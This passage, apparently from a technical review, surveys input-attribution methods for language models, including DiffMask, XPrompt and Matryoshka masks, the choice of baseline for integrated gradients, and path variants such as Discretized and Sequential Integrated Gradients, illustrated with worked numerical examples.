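This test is useful because the researchers knew roughly how the model worked. But the task suits DiffMask unusually well. Each hidden state had only two numbers, and a straight line separated relevant digits from irrelevant ones, so a small network could easily learn to tell them apart. For larger models, researchers have no such correct answer to compare with.

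De Cao and colleagues also tested how well the gates find the smallest sufficient set of words. They fitted gates separately to each of a set of film-review sentences of up to 25 words and compared the results with an exhaustive search. The gates found an optimal set for only 33% of sentences, though this was better than the 9% for REINFORCE, an older technique that learns from the scores of random trials.

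The full method masked 46% of the input tokens for a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of such sentences, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 37.9% to 38.3%. Individual predictions may still have changed, since new errors can offset corrections. The method consistently masked determiners, pronouns and punctuation and kept adjectives and nouns. It masked strongly positive and negative words later than neutral ones.

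De Cao and colleagues also masked hidden states instead of input words. BERT's start and end markers were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important. The researchers suggest that BERT uses these positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence. Attribution to input words alone would not have shown this.

De Cao and colleagues then returned to the question about the Broncos, using a 24-layer BERT trained on SQuAD. Exhaustive erasure discarded the question and kept little besides the answer, "Stanford University". Averaged over layers, DiffMask kept the question, the verb for practising in both sentences of the paragraph, and the named places that could have been answers. The model could discard the hotel where the Broncos stayed only after between 13 and 16 layers. This is a much more believable account of how the model reads the paragraph, although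 they stress that a believable account is not necessarily faithful.

Across the dataset, punctuation stayed unmasked until after layer 17 on average, perhaps because sentence boundaries help locate an answer. Masks from the higher layers removed more than 95% of tokens but preserved over 90% of predictions. When BERT chose a wrong answer, the tokens of the correct answer stayed unmasked about 60% of the time, which may mean that it was still a candidate.

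### Masks for larger language models

With a chatbot, the output to preserve is a whole passage of text, and training small networks for each task becomes less attractive. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, warn that turning a continuous mask into a binary one can introduce a significant error, so they search over binary masks from the start. Their method looks for a fixed number of tokens whose joint removal makes the original answer least likely, rather than for tokens that preserve the answer when kept.

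Removing words together matters when their meanings overlap. In "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes little, because the model can infer one from the other. A method that removes one word at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both. XPrompt chooses its first set of tokens with a single gradient calculation. It then repeatedly swaps a token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the answer becomes less likely.

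Chang and colleagues tested this on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. The table shows the probability that the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave its original answer with three tokens missing from the prompt, divided by the probability with the full prompt.

| How the tokens were chosen | Instructions | News | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Removing one at a time | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
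| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| XPrompt | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

XPrompt directly minimises the quantity in this table, so its lead mainly shows that the search works. A fairer comparison is how similar in meaning the model's new answer is to its old one, where lower is better. XPrompt still came first, but by a smaller margin. On the news prompts, the similarity was 0.84 for XPrompt and 0.87 for integrated gradients. XPrompt looks for the words whose removal does the most damage, so it does not show whether those words would be enough by themselves.

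A mask can also be required to pass both tests. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, scores a set of image regions on how well they support the output alone and on how much the output degrades without them. Applied to text, the second test would probably rule out a remnant like "did", since deleting that word from the full question should change the output very little. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) restricts the search for short inputs differently, by requiring the shortened prompt to be natural language.

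The most recent change to mask learning comes from work on models' internal parts. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn which neurons, attention heads and other components a behaviour depends on. They criticise earlier mask learning, including gates like DiffMask's, as unstable and laborious to tune, because it has to balance the loss against a penalty on the number of parts kept. Changing that balance also requires training again.

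Their method has no such penalty. At each training step it draws a random budget k and gives component i, which has a learned score S_i, the mask value

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −1 and a budget of 1, the values are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. With a budget of 2, they rise to 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. The order stays the same, so one round of training ranks the components for every budget. A masked component takes its value from a run of the model on a contrasting input, not from a learned baseline.

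These masks are also soft, so a component at 0.10 could leak information during training. However, Arora and colleagues evaluate the ranking with masks of exactly 0 or 1, and a ranking that relied on leakage should do badly on that test. The method averaged 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating components, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. This suggests that exact zeros may matter less in training than De Cao and colleagues assumed, as long as the final test uses them.

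The method does not yet apply directly to words. It learns one score per component, which works for neurons because the model uses the same neurons for every text, but the fifth word changes from one sentence to the next. Arora and colleagues propose training a network to produce separate scores for each input, which would restore the part of DiffMask that predicts a mask from hidden states.

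## Choosing an uninformative baseline for text

A method that hides words must replace them with something. In integrated gradients, the replacement is the baseline, a reference input, and the method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real text. A baseline should carry no information, but researchers interpret this requirement differently, and their choice can affect whether a word appears to support a prediction or count against it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, neutral text and average embeddings as options, and warns that the choice substantially affects the results.

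### Blind spots on images

Choosing an uninformative baseline is already a problem for images. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this on a photograph of a killer whale, where the method fails to highlight the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour gives no attribution to pixels of that colour.

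They also give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from several measurements and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar reading and the baseline are both zero, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, although such a reading would be fatal. Zero cannot stand for a missing measurement here because it is a possible and alarming value.

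Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines. The image that differs most from the original in pixel values has no blind spot, but it reveals the original's outlines. Blur removes information better, but it gives higher attributions to fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. Random noise can match the original at some pixels by chance. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines removes most of the effect of these matches. The average can also be taken over baselines drawn from the training images.

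To compare the alternatives, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-rated pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. Blur did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A baseline can therefore score better because it resembles the way the test removes information, and this applies to text as well. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

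### Four demands

The literature makes at least four demands of a baseline:

- Neutral output: the score at the baseline is near zero, or the model is undecided between the possible answers.
- No information: the model finds nothing in the baseline that bears on its answer.
- No favoured word: the baseline is not closer to some words than to others.
- Familiar input: the model saw such inputs in training, so it has learned how to respond to them.

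A neutral output can mean one near zero or one that favours no class, and these two conditions can conflict. If a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive, an output near zero is a confident negative prediction, while an output of 0.5 favours neither class. If the model gives the one-word review "terrible" a probability of 0.02, the word's attribution is +0.01 against a baseline with an output of 0.01, but −0.48 against a baseline with an output of 0.5. Only the second attribution shows that the word made the prediction negative. With a thousand classes, the two conditions almost coincide, because an output that favours no class gives each one a probability of 0.001.

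A baseline can also carry information even when the model's output for it is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a score near zero but point out that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant could include traces of it. They therefore also recommend that the baseline contain no signal at all. In text, a classifier might be undecided about a review containing both "wonderful" and "dreadful", even though both words are strong cues.

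An input that looks empty to a person may still be informative to the model. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes between baselines that are uninformative with respect to people, the data and the model. For example, a black image looks blank to people but is maximally informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

For text, the hardest requirements to reconcile are that a baseline be familiar to the model and that it contain no information. The inputs most familiar to a language model are ordinary sentences, which are full of information. An empty input is unfamiliar unless the developers deliberately included something like it in training.

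### How a word's sign can change

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in a linear score, where each word has a fixed value and a text's score is the sum of its words' values. Integrated gradients then gives each word an attribution equal to its value minus that of the baseline token at the same position. The table applies this to three words from a film review.

| Word | Value | Attribution, baseline worth 0 | Attribution, baseline worth 0.5 |
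|---|---|---|---|
| "plot" | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| "superb" | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| "slow" | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Sum | 0.7 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

"Plot" supports the positive label when the baseline token is worth 0 but counts against it when the baseline token is worth 0.5, because the value of "plot" lies between the two. Both calculations are correct, but they compare "plot" with different baselines. In each case, the attributions add up to the change in score. With the second baseline, three tokens worth 0.5 score 1.5, so the change is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8.

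Both baselines give the same order from most positive to most negative, because changing the baseline value from 0 to 0.5 lowers every word's attribution by 0.5. A test that removes the words with the highest attributions would therefore give the same result for both, even though "plot" changes sign. If words are ranked by absolute size instead, "superb" comes first with the baseline value of 0 and "slow" comes first with 0.5. Language models are not linear, so changing the baseline can alter the order from most positive to most negative as well as the signs.

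### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for every word of a text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of length zero. They concede that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text model, unlike a black image for an image model, but say that it works well in their experience.

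The examples look sensible. In a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs, "how many" received credit for predicting a number. The method also exposed a mistake in which the name "charles" received credit for predicting a yes-or-no answer. In a translation model, the German "morgen" depended mostly on "morning". These examples show that zero can be a useful baseline, but they do not compare it with any other.

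The argument about length is weaker for newer models. Sundararajan and colleagues developed it before BERT, which adds a position vector to each embedding and rescales the result, removing most differences in length. A zero embedding is therefore no longer a faint input to the model. It ends up about as long as the vector for a real word but corresponds to no token, so it is unlike the inputs BERT was trained on.

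Llama responds differently to zeros because it adds no position vectors and its layers add no constants. If every embedding is zero, including the one for the marker that opens the text, every layer outputs zero and every token in the vocabulary gets the same probability, which is 1 in 32,000 for Llama 2. These equal probabilities are as neutral as an output can be, but they result from the arithmetic of the layers, not from anything Llama learned about missing words. They are no longer guaranteed if the opening marker keeps its normal embedding, as it often does in a baseline, because attention can pass information from the marker to the other positions.

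### Padding and [MASK]

Padding tokens fill up short texts so that they can be processed together with longer ones. The software normally hides these tokens from the model. If a researcher uses padding as a baseline because it looks like a natural blank, the model processes its embedding as if it were a word, which never happens in ordinary training.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against using padding as a baseline because its embedding is untrained and could lie arbitrarily close to some words and far from others. He recommends [MASK] for models that have it. He expects its embedding to be about equally close to every word because [MASK] replaces random words in training.

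Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer [MASK], but for nearly the opposite reason. They suggest that training may have changed the padding embedding. Both accounts may be partly right. BERT uses the same embedding table to represent input tokens and to score candidates for a masked word. Padding is never the correct candidate, so training can change its embedding even though the model never learns to treat padding as a missing word.

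Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output of a model for baselines of different lengths, made entirely of [MASK] or entirely of padding.

| Tokens in the baseline | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output for padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For texts of 25 tokens or more, [MASK] gives a much more neutral output than padding does. For a single token, neither is close to neutral. The table omits the model and the unit, but some values are above 1, so they cannot be probabilities. If they are the log-odds of one label, that label has a probability of about 75% with 100 padding tokens, 52% with 100 [MASK] tokens, and 80% with a single [MASK]. The same token can therefore be neutral at one length but not at another, so researchers should check the output at the length of the text they are studying.

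Enguehard tested how the baseline affects attributions, using three classifiers and three collections of film reviews. He used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the test hides the 20% of words with the highest attributions. Higher values are better. The table gives the results for plain integrated gradients, first with padding and then with [MASK] as the baseline.

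| Classifier | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.186 → 0.534 | 0.208 → 0.341 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.169 → 0.441 | 0.151 → 0.354 |
| BERT | 0.235 → 0.345 | 0.117 → 0.302 | 0.201 → 0.307 |

[MASK] did better in all nine cases, and again in all nine on sufficiency, which measures how much the prediction changes when only the highest-rated words remain. The gap was often much smaller for Enguehard's own method, which replaces one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. For BERT on SST2, that method scored 0.393 with padding and 0.392 with [MASK]. Much of the harm from padding may therefore come from filling the whole sentence with it.

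These results are good evidence that [MASK] is a better baseline than padding for sentiment classifiers of this kind. They do not establish Enguehard's explanation, because he did not measure how far either embedding is from those of ordinary words. BERT is trained to predict the word that [MASK] replaces, which doesn't require the embedding of [MASK] to be equally far from every word.

A baseline made entirely of [MASK] tokens is also unlike the text BERT was trained on. BERT's training hides only a small share of the words in each sentence, so the model can use the rest to predict the missing ones, but this baseline leaves no other words to use. Developers usually then fine-tune a sentiment classifier on complete sentences, so its sentiment training may not have included any text containing [MASK].

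### A comparison on RoBERTa

A later comparison was much less favourable to [MASK]. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) studied BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. The score can be positive or negative, so zero is a natural neutral point. They tried four baselines, the zero vector, [MASK], padding and the mean of all RoBERTa's input embeddings, on 4,735 short texts: tweets about Covid-19, sentences from film reviews, sentences from accounts of verbal abuse, and very short tweets.

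The four baselines performed similarly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. [MASK] was consistently the worst, by a small margin that the researchers describe as statistically significant, and they could not distinguish the performance of the other three. The zero vector gave an output closer to zero than [MASK] did at every text length. Padding and the mean embedding came closer still for texts of roughly 10 to 20 tokens, but their outputs were further from zero for shorter and longer texts.

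[MASK] did best only on approximation error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, divided by that change. The zero vector was close behind, and padding and the mean embedding did worst. This error measures how easy the calculation is, not whether the baseline is blank, and using more points along the path can reduce it. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector because it did well on every measure.

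It is not obvious why [MASK] clearly beat padding in Enguehard's tests but narrowly lost to it here, especially since both studies included a model based on RoBERTa. The studies used different tasks and ranked words differently. Aghababaei and colleagues rank words by the absolute size of their scores, which can change the order, as it does for "superb" and "slow". The tests may also remove words differently. Enguehard describes masking words, while Aghababaei and colleagues describe removing them. If Enguehard's tests replaced words with [MASK], they may have favoured the [MASK] baseline, just as the blur test favoured the blur baseline on images.

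I would not treat either ranking as a general rule. Padding was not clearly better than every alternative in either study, and Aghababaei and colleagues' results suggest that a baseline can make the output more neutral without noticeably improving the attributions.

### Averages of words

When the score is linear, the mean embedding's score is the average score of all the words in the vocabulary. Attributions against this baseline therefore average zero over the vocabulary, so it favours no group of words. But the mean gives an obscure word piece as much weight as "the", and there may be no actual token near it.

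The three-token language from earlier shows how badly the mean can fail when the score is not linear. The tokens were A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−1.2, 0), with scores of −0.25, 1.75 and −2.01. Their mean is about (−0.07, 0.67), which scores 3.95, almost the maximum of 4 and far above any real token. The zero vector scores 3.75. For a text of one token, the attribution is simply the token's score minus the score of the baseline:

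| Baseline | Score at the baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 3.75 | −4.00 | −2.00 | −5.76 |
| Mean embedding | 3.95 | −4.20 | −2.20 | −5.96 |
| Average over A, B and C as baselines | −0.17 | −0.08 | +1.92 | −1.84 |

When the baseline is the zero vector or the mean embedding, every token appears to suppress the feature, even B, which activates it more than any other token. The last row shows the average attribution over three baselines, one for each real token. B's attribution is then positive because its score is compared with the scores of real tokens, not with the score at a point between their embeddings.

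Sturmfels and colleagues describe the general version of this procedure, expected gradients, which an earlier paper by Erion and colleagues introduced. It averages integrated gradients over baselines x′ drawn from a distribution D:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

If D is the training data, every baseline is a text the model was trained on. Each baseline carries plenty of information, but much of it averages out because it differs from one baseline to the next. The attributions add up to the difference between the text's score and the baselines' average score. If the data has as many positive reviews as negative ones, that average can be neutral even though no single review is.

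On images, expected gradients needs more samples than ordinary integrated gradients to reach the same accuracy. Text is harder to compare because sentences differ in length and word order. If the baseline is another review, the method compares the fifth word of one text with the fifth word of the other, which may be a different part of speech. Sampling replacement words that fit the sentence avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how the researcher chooses those words. Averaging over baselines also means choosing a whole distribution instead of a single baseline, and a word can look positive when compared with complaints but negative when compared with praise.

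### Undecided and learned baselines

Tan proposes to search for the baseline directly. The best baseline is the input for which the model's output probabilities have the highest entropy H, which means that the model is as undecided as possible:

$$x' = \arg\max_x \; H\big(\text{softmax}(f(x))\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here f(x) is the vector of raw output scores. Finding the baseline takes one run of gradient ascent per model, and the same baseline is used for every text. It depends on the model's behaviour, unlike a black image, which is chosen because it looks blank to people.

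Tan first tested the idea on synthetic tabular data in which he knew which columns determined the label. He used baselines with the same value in every column and varied that value across its whole range. The attributions were most accurate near the value at which the network's prediction was most uncertain.

He then did the same with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the correct attribution for each pixel there, so he combined the results of several attribution methods and used that instead. For two networks, the baseline that agreed best with the combined result was almost the same as the most undecided input. For two others, whose most undecided input was far from zero, the best baseline moved in the same direction but matched less closely. This is moderate evidence, since agreement with other methods does not show that the attributions are right.

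Restricting the search to a single number leaves it little room to find strange inputs. On text, the equivalent would be one embedding repeated at every position, which has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. Gradient ascent with that much freedom tends to end far from any token, as it did for neurons in BERT. Many inputs could also leave the model equally undecided. In the earlier example, F = min(x₁, x₂), the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gave the same output but led integrated gradients to credit different inputs. Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures also suggest that an embedding that leaves the model undecided at one input length may not at another.

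A researcher can also learn the baseline together with the mask, as De Cao and colleagues did in DiffMask. A learned baseline is not necessarily uninformative, because training favours any vector that helps to reproduce the model's outputs. De Cao and colleagues found this when they tried and failed to fit a baseline to a single example. Sharing one vector across a whole dataset limits the problem, because a single vector cannot contain the answer for every text, but it can still contain whatever most of the texts have in common.

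### Why next-word models have no trained blank

A next-word model learns from ordinary text in which every position holds a real token, so nothing in its training teaches it to treat a particular vector as missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this point about the zero vector and padding in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

The usual advice for these models is thus a fallback. Enguehard suggests padding for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or the zero vector. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers commonly use its end-of-text marker instead. This marker is familiar to the model, but it carries information because it separates unrelated documents in the training data. A baseline made of these markers therefore indicates that one text has finished and another is about to start.

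The unknown-word token has an advantage as a baseline, but it favours some words over others. Older models with a fixed list of words used it for every word outside the list, so they learned to handle a word whose identity they did not know. But the words it replaced were mostly rare ones, such as names, misspellings and foreign words, and the model could learn to expect a word of that kind. Many newer models have little or no use for the token because they can build any word from smaller pieces, down to single bytes. Neither Enguehard nor Aghababaei and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

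Another possible baseline is a token that almost never appeared in the model's training data, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Some of these tokens lie near the centres of clusters of embeddings, so they look like neutral averages. One might also expect a token with no learned meaning to add nothing to a text.

However, a model that has learned nothing about a token has not necessarily learned to ignore it. A masked model can treat [MASK] as a gap because training repeatedly made it use the surrounding words instead. A rare token gets no such training. Its embedding may still be close to its random initial values, and the later layers process it like any other vector. Wu and colleagues identify these tokens by models' failure to repeat them reliably, which suggests that models respond to them erratically rather than neutrally.

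Training can also move the embedding of a rare token without giving the token a meaning. GPT-2, for example, uses the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. At each prediction, training slightly lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next, so it repeatedly shifts the embedding of a token that almost never does. Two rare tokens could therefore end up with different embeddings and, used as baselines, give different attributions, with no principled reason to prefer either.

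Developers can fine-tune an existing model on texts with masked tokens so that it learns to treat the mask token as a blank. Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with this approach and say the guarantees are weaker than when masking is part of the original training. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the attributions explain the new version, which may behave differently from the one a researcher set out to study.

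### Diffusion models with a trained [MASK]

Masked diffusion language models offer a more direct solution, because they generate text by filling in [MASK] tokens. LLaDA, the model that rewrites prompts in EPO-Inpainting, works this way. So does Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs described in August 2026. Madsen and colleagues designed it so that people could trace its outputs to the input, to internal concepts and to similar training data.

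In training, they divide each text into blocks and draw a random number t between 0 and 1 for each block. Each token in the block has probability t of being replaced with [MASK], and the model is trained to recover the missing tokens. On average, half of the tokens are masked, a much larger share than in BERT. Earlier blocks can be partly masked while the model recovers tokens in later ones, so it also learns to continue from an incomplete context.

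Madsen and colleagues compute attributions using integrated gradients, with the embedding of [MASK] as the baseline. They argue that this embedding has become a learned representation of "no information at this position", so the method compares each token with a state the model has learned to represent. This justification is stronger than any available for the zero vector or padding in a next-word model.

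The training schedule only partly supports the claim. Training certainly included otherwise complete texts with a single masked token, but it almost certainly never included a long text made entirely of [MASK] tokens. Standard integrated gradients would use such a text as the baseline for a long prompt. Each block draws its own t, so the chance that t exceeds 0.9 in ten successive blocks is one in ten billion. If the schedule drew one t for the whole text, a comparably masked input would occur about one time in ten.

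Training covers only the two ends of the path from [MASK] to the real token, because each token is either intact or fully replaced. This contradicts Madsen and colleagues' further claim that the path runs through states on which the model was trained. Neither Steerling-8B nor BERT was trained on a vector halfway between [MASK] and "doctor", for example.

The developers themselves claim that this baseline makes attributions reliable. They support the claim by describing how they trained the model. The four interpretability measures they track as their models grow concern the model's internal concepts, not its attributions to input tokens. Their definition of a faithful attribution requires both a familiar baseline and an attribution that predicts how the output changes when someone replaces a token.

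Integrated gradients can fail that requirement even with a perfectly uninformative baseline. In the earlier example of F = min(x₁, x₂), using (0, 0) as the baseline attributed the entire output of 1 to x₁, even though replacing either input with 0 lowers the output to 0. A researcher with access to Steerling-8B could look for similar failures by replacing one prompt token at a time with [MASK] and comparing the change in output with the token's attribution. Repeating the comparison with the zero vector as the baseline would show how much the trained [MASK] contributes.

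## The path from the baseline to the sentence

Integrated gradients needs a path as well as a baseline. On text, it usually moves all the embeddings of a sentence at once, each in a straight line from the baseline to the real word. Halfway along, the sentence "not very good" is represented by three vectors that match no word in the vocabulary. The attributions add up to the change in output for any smooth path, a property called completeness, but the path affects how much of that change each word receives.

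This happens only because words interact. If a score were a sum of separate contributions from each word, a word's attribution would be its contribution at the end of the path minus its contribution at the start. Passing through meaningless embeddings would do no harm, as long as the points were close enough together to sum the gradients accurately. In a real model, the gradient for one word depends on the current embeddings of the others, so a meaningless embedding for one word can distort the attributions of other words.

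The sum can also be hard to calculate, especially from a zero baseline. In the earlier example, a layer divides the embedding (3, 4) by its length. If the score is the length of the layer's output, it rises from 0 to 1 along the path but reaches 0.85 within the first thousandth of it. The average gradient should be 1, but 50 evenly spaced points give about 0.001 if the first point lies one step from the baseline, and about 32 if the first point is the baseline itself. Llama's first layer rescales its input in much the same way, so a few points near zero could dominate the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how, on images, noise that accumulates along the straight path led Kapishnikov and colleagues to develop a variant called Guided Integrated Gradients.

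### A three-word sentence

Suppose that a sentiment model scores "good" at 2, "very good" at 3, "not good" at −2 and "not very good" at −1, with [MASK] in place of any missing word. Let n, v and g run from 0 to 1 as "not", "very" and "good" move from [MASK] to their real embeddings. A simple function with these scores is

$$F(n, v, g) = 2g + vg - 4ng$$

The gradient is −4g for "not", g for "very" and 2 + v − 4n for "good". On the straight path, n, v and g all equal α:

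| α | "not" | "very" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Average (attribution) | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions add up to −1, the full change in output. "Good" gets a positive attribution because "not" is too weak to reverse it during the first half of the path. In the complete sentence, however, the gradient for "good" is −1, and replacing "good" with [MASK] would raise the score from −1 to 0. The positive attribution comes from blends that do not occur in ordinary text.

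### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, still moved all the words together but bent the path towards real words. They required the path to be monotonic, which means that every coordinate of an embedding moves from its baseline value to its final value without turning back or overshooting. If a coordinate has to go from 0 to 1, the values 0, 0.2, 0.7, 1 are allowed, but 0, 0.7, 0.2, 1 are not. Because the steps can differ in size, each gradient has its own weight:

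$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

The method builds the path backwards, from each word to the baseline:

1. Choose an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between the word and the baseline. Replace the others with the word's own coordinates, moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline, where m is the number of points.
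3. Make the adjusted vector the next point on the path, then search again from the anchor, until the path has m points.
4. Calculate the gradients along the finished path and add them up with the formula above.

Sanyal and Ren tried two ways of choosing the anchor. MAXCOUNT takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range. GREEDY adjusts every neighbour and takes the one that moves least. Suppose the word is at (1, 1), the baseline is at (0, 0) and m is 10, so any coordinate out of range becomes 0.9. The word has two neighbours, at (0.8, 3) and (1.05, 1.05). MAXCOUNT picks the first because it has one coordinate in range and the second has none. GREEDY picks the second because adjusting it to (0.9, 0.9) moves it only 0.21, while adjusting the first to (0.8, 0.9) moves it 2.1.

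The experiments used a padding baseline with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, the film-review collections that Enguehard later used. On SST2, GREEDY raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310 for DistilBERT and from 0.237 to 0.292 for BERT. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred the new method's explanations to those of integrated gradients, so the explanations looked convincing.

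Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat the alternatives in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For RoBERTa, however, its best comprehensiveness score was about the same as the straight path's on SST2 (0.227 compared with 0.222) and Rotten Tomatoes (0.148 compared with 0.149), and lower on IMDB (0.198 compared with 0.226). Yet on SST2 the average distance from a point on RoBERTa's path to the nearest real word dropped from 0.669 to 0.439, a larger reduction than for either of the other models. Passing closer to words therefore does not reliably improve the attributions.

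An experiment with random anchors raises a similar doubt. On DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren measured the log-odds score, which is more negative when hiding the highest-rated words damages the prediction more. On IMDB, the score was −0.446 for the straight path, −0.834 with anchors drawn randomly from the whole vocabulary, and −0.878 for the better of the two heuristics. Random anchors gave about 90% of the better heuristic's improvement over the straight path. They take this as evidence that being near any real word helps, but they did not test a bent path that stays away from words.

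In theory, the attributions still add up to the change in output. In practice, the error depends on the number of points, and for DistilBERT on SST2 it moved in the wrong direction:

| Points on the path | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, straight path | 8.1% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Error, discretized path | 2.3% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 11.0% |

Adding points to the straight path makes each step smaller, but adding them to the discretized path creates more detours through other words. Each step uses the same kind of first-order estimate as HotFlip, which is unreliable over long distances. Three rounds of adding the midpoint between every pair of neighbouring points reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but this took about eight times as many gradients, and the log-odds score got slightly worse.

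Enguehard disputes the need for a monotonic path. Sanyal and Ren say that approximating the integral requires one, but a more general kind of integral also works when a coordinate reverses direction. Without this requirement, the path could pass exactly through real words, and step 2 would be unnecessary.

### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard objected to moving all the words together, since the intermediate sentences might mean something quite different from the original. His method gives each word its own baseline, the original sentence with only that word replaced by [MASK]. It works as follows:

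1. Replace one word with [MASK] and leave the rest of the sentence intact.
2. Move that word's embedding in a straight line from [MASK] to its real value, and average the gradients along the way.
3. Multiply the average by the change in the embedding and add up the coordinates to get the word's score.
4. Repeat this for every word, then divide all the scores by the length of the vector they form.

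Step 4 changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking. In "not very good", the sequential path holds "very" and "good" at 1 while "not" moves, so the gradient for "not" is −4 throughout. Likewise, the gradient is 1 for "very" and −1 for "good". The table compares these scores, before step 4, with those from the straight path and from two paths that restore the words one by one and leave each in place.

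| Path | "not" | "very" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, all words together | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Restoring words from left to right | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Restoring words from right to left | −4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The sequential scores don't add up to the change in output, because both "not" and "good" receive the full effect of their interaction. Restoring the words cumulatively solves this but makes the result depend on the order. Enguehard suggests a similar variant for next-word models such as GPT-2, with earlier tokens fixed and later ones masked. Averaging each word's score over all six orders gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result. Here the Shapley values are −2, 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for the straight path. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes Shapley integrated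 gradients, which samples baselines to approximate this kind of calculation.

Another method, Integrated Directional Gradients, assigns importance to combinations of features as well as single features, so a phrase such as "not good" can receive its own score. Ballestero Ribó (2025) explores this method in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*.

There is a much cheaper way to calculate Enguehard's scores. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when an input and its baseline differ in only one variable, completeness gives that variable the whole change in output. The same argument applies to a whole embedding:

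$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

Here x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, and j runs over the coordinates of its embedding. The score before step 4 therefore equals the effect of masking the word, which takes one extra forward pass to measure. A path through real words would give the same score. For a sentence of 25 words, about the average on SST2, Enguehard's usual 50 points per word require 1,250 gradient evaluations, while direct masking requires 26 forward passes. He did not include direct masking in his comparison, so his results give no reason to prefer the gradients.

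The equivalence helps explain what the method measures: the change in an output score when a baseline representing absence replaces one token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines input attribution the same way. By that definition, "good" should receive −1 in the example, but ordinary integrated gradients gives it a positive score. However, scoring words one at a time underestimates the influence of words with overlapping meanings, such as "doctor" and "patient" in the earlier example.

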